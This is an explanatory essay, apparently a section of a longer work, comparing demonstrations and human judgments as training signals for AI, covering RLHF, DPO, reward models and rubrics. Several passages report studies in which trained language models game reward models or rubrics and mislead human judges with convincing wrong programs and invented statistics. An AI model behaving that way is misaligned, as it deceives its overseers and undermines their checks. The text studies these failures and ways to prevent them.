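| Form | Producing | Judging | Is there an objective answer? |
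|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | recalling a name | picking it from a list | yes |
| Computational | finding a solution | checking it | yes |
| Aesthetic | writing like Shakespeare | recognizing that the writing is brilliant | no |

The gap between stating and verifying facts can close. With enough training, most of Davidson and colleagues' language models could state the invented facts as reliably as they could verify them. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to state the invented facts faster than the ability to verify them. Commercial models showed the same pattern. They could often both state and verify facts that many people write about, such as closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, but never fully mastered old lottery numbers. Judgments can therefore help with partly learned facts, but not when the judge doesn't know the fact either.

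In matters of taste, we can check a judgment only against other judgments, because there is no independent correct answer. If people prefer a program's new stories to its old ones, the new stories count as better because people prefer them.

Leike also appeals to P versus NP, the distinction behind the computational form. Even if the two classes differ, this supports the general argument less than it may seem to:

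- It concerns the hardest cases as problems grow. Finding the best route between five towns is easy, whatever the answer to P versus NP.
- It requires an exact checking procedure. Nobody has one for a good story or a good refrigerator. If a shopper did have a quick formula for a refrigerator's quality, they could apply it to every model in the shop and buy the best, so choosing would be easy too.
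- Some things are harder to check than to produce. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can tell whether any given program will.

Comparing two attempts can also be easy even when it is hard to tell whether either is the best possible. A driver with two routes through 50 towns can add up the distances to see which is shorter, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm, in every case, that a route is the shortest possible. Training on comparisons only requires people to judge which attempt is better, which is one reason it suits tasks where nobody has seen a perfect performance.

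### Choosing the best of sixteen drafts

A simple case shows how much judging can help. Suppose a person writes 16 drafts with equal skill, and the quality of the drafts follows a normal distribution. A perfect judge would pick the best draft, which is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

Now suppose the judge's scores have a correlation ρ of 0.6 with true quality. If G is a draft's quality and P its score, both measured in standard deviations from the mean, then

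G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is everything about the draft's quality that the judge missed. Choosing the draft with the highest P doesn't favor high or low values of Z, so Z averages zero in the chosen draft. Its expected quality is therefore

ρ × expected highest score = 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove this rule for any number of drafts.

| Drafts | Perfect judge | Judge with a correlation of 0.6 |
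|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.41 |

A draft that scores 1.06 is better than about 86 percent of what this person writes. The judge who chose it isn't especially good. With a correlation of 0.6, the judge picks the better of two random drafts only about 70 percent of the time. Under the same assumptions, a program that learned to reproduce all 16 drafts in equal proportion would score 0 on average.

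A better judge needs far fewer drafts to get the same result. The judge with a correlation of 0.6 needs roughly 370 drafts to match what a perfect judge gets from 16.

The calculation assumes that the drafts vary independently. If half of the variance in quality comes from a weakness that all 16 drafts share, a perfect judge gains only 1.77 × √0.5 = 1.25 standard deviations. If a person always steers the cup along the detour, the judge gains nothing, because there is no other path to choose.

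The formula also assumes that scores and quality are jointly normal, so that the judge's errors are no worse among high-scoring drafts than among others. Reddy M and Karmakar found that this assumption often fails. In one experiment, a program learned to judge short computer programs by their surface features, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with quality. The formula predicts that it should capture half of a perfect judge's gain, but with 4,096 candidates it captured about a third. Language models that judged answers to real programming problems had a correlation of only 0.12, but they captured 74 percent of the gain with 32 candidates because they ranked the best answers well. The formula therefore helps explain why judging helps but doesn't reliably predict how much. When a judge selects from very many candidates, its mistakes can even make the result worse.

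Choosing among 16 drafts requires the program to produce all 16 for every answer. Training on judgments instead makes better drafts more likely, so the program needs fewer attempts, and the drafts in the next round of comparisons are better on average.

### From a backflip to written summaries

In the 2017 backflip experiment, a simulated robot learned from people's comparisons of its attempts, and nobody demonstrated a backflip to it. The comparisons could begin long before the robot had landed a flip, because a person can see which of two failed attempts turned further. At three to five seconds per comparison, a person can make at most 720 to 1,200 comparisons in an hour.

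Leike recalls that when the work began, he thought it reasonably likely to fail. It took several iterations and some skilled tuning, but others could later replicate it.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used comparisons to train language models to summarize text. Leike calls this the first convincing evidence that the method works for language models and for goals as vague as a good summary. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT, an early model for following instructions, with about 50,000 comparisons. According to Leike, this raised people's ratings as much as making the model more than 100 times larger would have.

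These results helped make training on comparisons standard practice, but the language model results don't show that judgments can replace demonstrations. Each of these models had learned to write by predicting human text before anyone compared its answers. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that most language model training is imitation, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from the model this imitation produces.

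### Why a reward model helps when it adds no information

Engineers can train a policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Or they can train a reward model on the comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to maximize the reward model's scores.

The longer route usually works better, which is puzzling. The reward model learns from the same comparisons, so it can't contain any information about people's preferences that the comparisons lack. The policy's new answers add no such information either, because the reward model scores them instead of a person.

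In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) first prove that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. DPO scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. If every scoring rule the reward model can learn corresponds to a policy, and every policy corresponds to such a rule, then the same rule best fits the comparisons on both routes.

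They then compared the routes on summarization, using the same data, starting model and optimization method for both. On the longer route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the longer route's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant when they trained on smaller fractions of the data.

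Several obvious explanations did not hold up:

- More training pairs might make it easier to find a good policy. Nearly tripling their number, by adding texts that people had not compared summaries of, barely helped.
- Reward models might make better use of varied comparisons. The longer route still improved on DPO when all the summaries came from a single policy.
- The longer route might keep the policy closer to its starting point. Both routes used the same penalty for moving away from it.

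Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that a checker is simpler to learn than a generator. In their example of a maze, a reward needs to specify only that the path should reach the exit without passing through a wall, and a modest number of comparisons could teach that. A policy has to specify the right direction at every point. Once a program has learned the simple reward, reinforcement learning can work out the directions without more human input. Learning a reward first therefore limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

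Some evidence suggests that a model that judges summaries can be simpler than one that writes them. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and much larger reward models did no better.

If this explanation is right, the longer route should lose its advantage when checking is no easier than generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they asked for two-word summaries, which involve almost no planning. The longer route improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. Second, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one that a person wrote. An exact checker for this measure has to contain the person's summary, and a program that contains it can simply print it. Here the longer route brought no improvement, although there was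 still room for it, since a second round of DPO raised the score slightly.

These tests changed more than the gap. Two-word summaries vary less, so picking the best one gains less. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been inaccurate because a person's exact wording is hard to predict. If so, the selection arithmetic would also predict no gain. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others.

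### Learning to check without learning to produce

A language model trained with DPO can also act as a reward model, since its probabilities can be used to score answers. It usually ranks answers less accurately than a separate reward model. The simple explanation is that it has the harder job of learning to generate good answers as well as recognize them.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that this explanation is wrong. The score of an answer y is

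score(y) = β × log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where π is the trained model, π₀ is the starting model and β is a fixed scaling factor (not the rationality coefficient). To score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ, the model never needs to raise the probability of producing a correct answer by more than a factor of exp(δ/β).

Suppose this factor is 10, and the starting model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving a correct answer. Training could make every correct answer ten times as likely and the wrong ones slightly less likely. The model would then rank every correct answer above every wrong one, but its chance of giving a correct one would still be only 1 in 100 billion.

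Razin and colleagues confirmed this with *Hamiltonian cycles*, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, in general, hard to find. They trained a language model on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid. On new networks, the model picked the valid route 99.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than a separate reward model (98.0 percent). But it never produced a valid route when asked to generate one.

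The researchers attribute the usual ranking problem to the model's sensitivity to particular words. Raising the score of one answer may not raise the score of another with the same meaning but different wording. In their tests, language models acting as reward models did worse than separate reward models on paraphrased or translated answers, but did as well or better on mathematics and code.

This removes some of the support for Swamy and colleagues' explanation, which they had also used to account for the lower ranking accuracy. It doesn't refute their main claim, which is about the policies that training finds. If anything, the cycle experiment shows how little a policy may gain from learning to rank. But a separate reward model would not have solved the problem by itself, because reinforcement learning can reward a good answer only after the policy produces one, and this policy never produced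 a valid route.

### What demonstrations can do that judgments cannot

A demonstration can supply an answer that the program would never find. Suppose a network of ten points has exactly one Hamiltonian cycle. Ignoring starting point and direction, there are 9!/2 = 181,440 possible routes. One demonstration shows the right one. A judge who can only mark routes right or wrong would have to check about 90,000 on average. Even with perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions, finding the route could take 18 questions, since each answer at best halves the number of possibilities.

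Comparisons worked for the backflip because a partial turn is visibly better than no turn. They would not work for a language model that produced random letters, because nobody could tell which of two meaningless strings was the better summary. Training on demonstrations first can get a policy to produce attempts that differ in ways people can judge. All of Swamy and colleagues' runs started from a policy trained on demonstrations, so their results show what judgments add to demonstrations, not what judgments achieve alone.

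But the extra information in a demonstration isn't always useful. A written answer contains the writer's favorite phrases as well as the facts, and a recording of the cup contains the detour. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people perform badly enough.

Programs can also use the simplicity of checkers to learn from demonstrations. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, consider questions with many correct answers, such as a mathematics problem that people could write up in millions of ways. Cloning tries to match how often the demonstrator gives each answer, which can be very complicated even if the rule for what counts as correct is simple. Joshi and colleagues assume only that the rule comes from a limited list R. If every demonstration is correct, their method needs a number of demonstrations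 roughly proportional to

log |R| / ε

where |R| is the number of rules on the list and ε is the acceptable error rate. For a million possible rules and an error rate of 1 percent, this is about 1,400, ignoring constant factors. The number of correct answers to each question makes no difference. They prove that ordinary cloning can fail in the same situation.

If checkers are simpler than generators, that is a reason to learn a reward, but not necessarily to learn it from judgments. The reason to prefer judgments is that people may recognize better work than they can produce. Joshi and colleagues guarantee only that the program will do nearly as well as the demonstrator. If the demonstrator always shows path B, the program can match them without finding path A.

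### Training with rubrics in 2026

A *rubric* is a checklist of what makes an answer good. An expert can write down what they look for without writing a model answer, and a language model can then apply the checklist to as many answers as training requires. This extends judgment-based training to stories and advice, which have no answer key. It also fits the idea in Leike's talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that evaluating an answer is easier than generating one, and that helping a person evaluate is easier too.

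*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether a small language model can judge stories better than it writes them. The model wrote several stories for each prompt, compared every pair and chose the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, preferred these choices to stories the small model wrote in a single attempt. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

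Training on a fixed rubric did not make good use of this ability. The model's rubric scores rose almost to the maximum, but its stories did not consistently get better. It had learned to satisfy the judge's particular preferences. Motwani and colleagues therefore changed two things:

1. A frozen copy of the original model compares the new answers with each other instead of giving each a score. An answer's reward on a criterion is the share of the other answers that it beats.
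2. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

With three criteria, the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. In a group of eight answers, one that beats five of the other seven on the newest criterion scores 5/7, or 0.71, on that criterion. Comparisons still separate the answers once all of them are good, when absolute scores would all be close to the maximum. The changing weights make it harder to succeed by exploiting one criterion.

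Human raters preferred the trained model's creative writing to the original model's in 70.5 percent of comparisons. On FictionBench, a test of short stories judged by GPT-5.2, the trained model won 73.9 percent of comparisons with the original, while a model trained on a fixed rubric won 57.5 percent. The trained model's writing also stayed more varied, and it kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, whereas the fixed-rubric model stopped improving after a few hundred. On HealthBench, a test of conversations about health, the new method improved the original model's results by 14.6 percent.

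The advantage over a fixed rubric was much smaller on another writing test, with scores of 80.9 for the changing rubric, 80.3 for the fixed one and 77.0 for the original model. The human raters' 70.5 percent also comes from a comparison with the original model, so it doesn't show that people would prefer the changing rubric to the fixed one. The method needs no human comparisons during training, but someone still has to choose the criteria, and a model can't learn from a rubric about qualities that the rubric's author left out and the judging model doesn't recognize.

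## Where human judgment fails as a training signal

Judges' random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but the errors they share do not. Judges miss some flaws because they lack the skill to see them, and others because they don't look carefully enough. Training a program to earn high ratings can make the problem worse, because the program drifts toward whatever its judges overrate.

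### Flaws that judges cannot see

People may not realize how poorly they check. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, gave four mathematical problems to students and staff at a German university campus in three surveys over about six months. The hardest problem required finding the most profitable plan under several constraints. The last survey included a question about whether people could prove their solution to this problem correct. Of those who answered, 80.0 percent said they could, but only 11 of 23 people (47.8 percent) had solved the problem. On the three easier problems, the two percentages were within 5 points of each other.

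This is weaker evidence about checking than it looks, because the 47.8 percent figure is the accuracy of people's own answers, many of which they produced with ChatGPT's help. Nobody tested whether participants could catch an error in a solution they were shown. The sample was also very small, and another table in the paper lists accuracy on the same problem as 13.0 percent. Hümmer and colleagues suggest that future studies give people deliberately wrong solutions, which would measure checking directly.

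Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, doubts that checking is easy in general. He looks at things around his house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle and a refrigerator, and expects that close study of almost any of them would reveal faults he missed when he bought it. Noticing those faults may still be easier than building a better refrigerator, but a machine learns from the judgments people actually make. If no shopper can tell that a door seal will fail after three years, shoppers' choices contain no information about how long seals last. If the weak seal also makes the door close more smoothly, shoppers will prefer it, and a program trained on their choices will design weak seals.

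Similarly, writing a secure program can be easier than confirming that a stranger's program is secure. An inspector has to consider every way of attacking the program, while someone writing their own can stick to simple methods they understand.

### Judges who save effort

A judge who could find a flaw may not spend the time. The earlier calculation for paid judges assumed that they guess when they don't read. Suppose instead that they pick the longer answer, which is the better one half of the time. If each judge reads only 40 percent of the pairs and always chooses correctly after reading, the results are:

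| When judges don't read, they | Each judge is right | Two judges agree | The majority of a large group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| guess | 70% | 58% | almost always |
| pick the longer answer | 70% | 76% | half of the time |

When the shorter answer is better, only the 40 percent of judges who read it choose it, so the majority is wrong and hiring more judges doesn't help. A company that measured judges' quality by how often they agreed would prefer the second group. A reward model trained on that group's choices would score long answers too highly.

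There is some evidence that real judges share errors in this way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked ten engineering and computing students to judge whether programs were correct. Two students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If the students had made their errors independently, the correlation between their verdicts would have been about 0.49² = 0.24. They probably shared errors because they checked programs in much the same way, by running a few simple tests. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs.

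Wen and colleagues also cite research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. In another study they cite, a model trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site wrote longer but worse answers.

Paying for accuracy gives judges only a small reason to work harder. In a second task, Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on a two-choice question and $1.50 for a wrong one. In one condition, people who read for up to three minutes were right about 59 percent of the time, so they earned 14 cents more on average than they would have by guessing. They still used the full three minutes, but a contractor who does such work for a living might not.

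This kind of payment also requires someone to know the right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that comparisons of chatbot answers usually have no true label, because people can legitimately prefer different answers. The quality of the trained model is a poor check on any one person's effort, since it is known only later and depends on many people's work.

Some judges consult a language model, and its suggestions can change their judgments. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 annotators, who made more than 7,000 judgments. With a model's suggestions, they felt more confident and moved their labels toward the model's. They were no faster, so haste alone doesn't explain why they followed the suggestions, which may have anchored their judgments.

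The researchers then graded the model against these assisted labels. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was up to 0.56 higher on some labels than when they graded it against labels from people working without suggestions. Developers who let a model propose ratings for people to approve may therefore be comparing the model with its own output.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

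A reward model's scores can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call *overoptimization*. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2023. According to Reddy M and Karmakar, they found that training against a fixed reward model raised its scores, while true quality rose, peaked and then fell.

The earlier formula for choosing the best draft predicts that quality improves more slowly with a weak judge but does not fall, because it assumes that what the judge misses is unrelated to the judge's scores. That assumption fails if the drafts with the very highest scores got them because the judge was wrong.

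Suppose a program's answers have an average quality of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge gives nearly all of them a score equal to their quality. But one answer in 1,000 is a bluff, which has a quality of 0 and gets a score of 10. The judge's scores still correlate with quality at 0.95.

| Drafts | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
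| 16 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| 64 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 256 | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| 4,096 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

The chance that at least one draft is a bluff rises from 6 percent with 64 drafts to 63 percent with 1,000, and when there is a bluff, it wins. Reinforcement learning resembles choosing from a very large number of drafts, because it keeps making high-scoring answers more likely. In this example it would end up producing bluffs almost every time.

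Reddy M and Karmakar found the same pattern with short programs built from six simple instructions. Their learned judge scored each program by which instructions it contained, without running it. The true performance of the programs it chose was 0.08 with one candidate, peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. When they chose programs by running them, performance rose steadily to 0.83. With a larger set of possible programs, the learned judge's choices stopped improving but didn't get worse, so performance doesn't always collapse.

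A judge can overrate an answer even when nobody is trying to inflate the score. In tests with real programming problems, a language model was prompted to write answers that would inflate a judge's scores, and it failed. But in a collection of honest attempts, the judge's score exceeded the true result by 0.53 on answers selected because the judge had overrated them.

### People's accuracy after training on approval

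A reward model only approximates human judgment, so people might still reject the bad answers it overrates. Wen and colleagues tested this by having people judge a language model's answers from before and after it was trained to earn approval.

In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained this model with two rewards, one learned from people's verdicts on such arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, students had ten minutes to judge a program. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which was meant to imitate how the students checked them.

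| Task and reward | Judges' accuracy before | After | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 57.1% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 59.2% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 68.7% | 54.3% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges' effort did not drop. They used the full three minutes on questions before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. Its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and some contained invented statistics. When the researchers trained the model on true correctness instead, people accepted wrong answers far less often.

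These numbers may not apply far beyond this experiment because of how the models were trained. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the training code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that it cut the passages so short that in about 86 to 88 percent of cases the model could not have worked out the answer from the text it received. The reward models never received the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

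Chandna and colleagues repaired the setup with general preferences, one of the three, and switched to a newer model that could read whole passages. The share of correct answers rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original experiment. They did not repeat the tests with people.

The original figures are still good evidence that judges can become less accurate when a program learns to score well on a reward that doesn't depend on the facts, but not of how often this happens in ordinary training. If a program has the information it needs and the reward favors correct answers, answering correctly is an effective way to score well.

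### Helping judges find flaws

One remedy is to have a language model write a critique of each answer. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that it is much easier to decide whether a reported bug is real than to find it. Suppose a judge working alone catches 40 percent of flawed programs. A critic points to the real flaw in 70 percent of the flawed programs, and the judge recognizes 90 percent of those flaws. The judge then catches 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 percent with the critic's help and, unaided, 40 percent of the remaining 37 percent, for a total of about 78 percent.

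The gain would be smaller if the critic missed the same flaws as the judge, or if the judge believed the critic's false alarms. Saunders and colleagues studied written critiques in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues applied them to bugs in model-written code in 2024. Wen and colleagues note that Saunders's group tested its method on subtle, misleading errors, unlike most researchers working on ways to help judges. A critic that catches obvious errors may be little help with the errors that survive training. The critic can also be lenient, as the reasoning models were when they graded flawed solutions with right answers.

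Another approach is to train the program to be easier to check. Reddy M and Karmakar cite 2024 work by Kirchner and colleagues in which models that learned to convince a weaker checker produced reasoning that people also found easier to check.

Splitting a judgment into parts can help when an answer consists of steps. Reddy M and Karmakar cite two studies in which scoring each step worked better on hard mathematics than scoring only the final result. A judge who looks at one step at a time can't skip to the conclusion, and the step scores show where the solution went wrong. But correct steps can still leave something out, so someone also has to check the whole solution.

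The most direct remedy is to check some of the judge's scores against actual results. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a language model to write programs with a fixed, learned reward model. The reward model's scores rose while the programs' true performance fell by 90 percent. When they repeated the training but regularly refitted the reward model to the results of running a tenth of the programs, true performance ended up six times as high as with the fixed reward model. Refitting to the same number of verdicts from a language model worked less well, so the benefit came from the true results, not just from fresh labels.

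Checks are most useful on the answers the program currently produces, because training steers it toward answers that the judge mistakenly rates highly. In simpler experiments, checking one such answer helped about as much as checking ten random ones. Engineers can test code or a bridge design, but for a story they can only ask more careful judges, who may share the original judges' tastes.

### What written standards leave out

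Engineers can also replace case-by-case judgments with a rubric, an answer key or a set of tests. But writing a complete standard requires production as well as judgment, because the writer has to think of every kind of acceptable answer. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on both skills. The models were good at judging whether a program was correct, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90. However, the test suites they wrote accepted only 19 to 42 percent of correct programs, because the tests included requirements that weren't in the task.

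Reviewers can see a wrong entry in an answer key and object to it, but they have to think of a missing entry on their own. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. In 43,227 scored items from a deployed system, omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions by about ten to one.

Such gaps matter in training because the program loses reward for correct answers missing from the answer key. On a word task where the researchers knew every acceptable answer, training with a model-written key gave accuracy 1.9 points lower than training with the complete key. On a synonym task, the difference was 18.5 points, but the reference dictionary for that task was incomplete.

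These results come from models that wrote each standard in one attempt, without reasoning first. When a short rule covered all the acceptable answers, the same models could write it as a program almost perfectly. The study did not test people, who can reread and revise a rubric. But nobody has a short rule for good stories or good medical advice, so people who write rubrics for them probably leave things out too.

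One remedy is to test each standard on an answer known to be correct and discard the standards that reject it. With test suites for programs, this reduced the share of correct programs wrongly rejected from 58 to 92 percent down to 5 percent or less. Only 5 to 39 percent of the suites passed the check, but the researchers recovered many more by running a correct program and replacing the suites' wrong expected results with its output.

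### When a demonstration is the better signal

That repair needs a correct answer to start from, which a skilled person can provide as a demonstration. Demonstrations are also better than judgments when people can do a task well but can't see whether someone else has. A robot might grip a cup hard enough to start a crack that leaks a week later, but on video its grip looks the same as a gentle one. People who handle cups every day grip them gently without thinking, and a recording of their grip force includes the information that judges can't see.

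For answers that are right or wrong, engineers can compare the two signals directly. Suppose a program solves 20 percent of some hard problems, and judges accept 90 percent of its correct solutions. If they also accept 29.6 percent of the wrong ones, as the students did before training, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.296) = 43 percent

If the judges accept 47.9 percent of the wrong solutions, as they did afterward, the share of accepted solutions that are correct falls to 32 percent. A person who can solve half of these problems would then provide more reliable examples than the solutions the judges approve. The judges' approval is more reliable when they rarely accept a wrong solution, even if they could solve few of the problems themselves.

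The choice between demonstrations and judgments also depends on how strongly training optimizes for the judge's approval. A judge who is right about nearly all ordinary answers can safely choose among 16 drafts, but may be a poor guide for reinforcement learning that runs for thousands of steps without new checks. Behavioral cloning copies the demonstrator's faults, but it doesn't maximize a score, so it doesn't add faults that judges happen to like.
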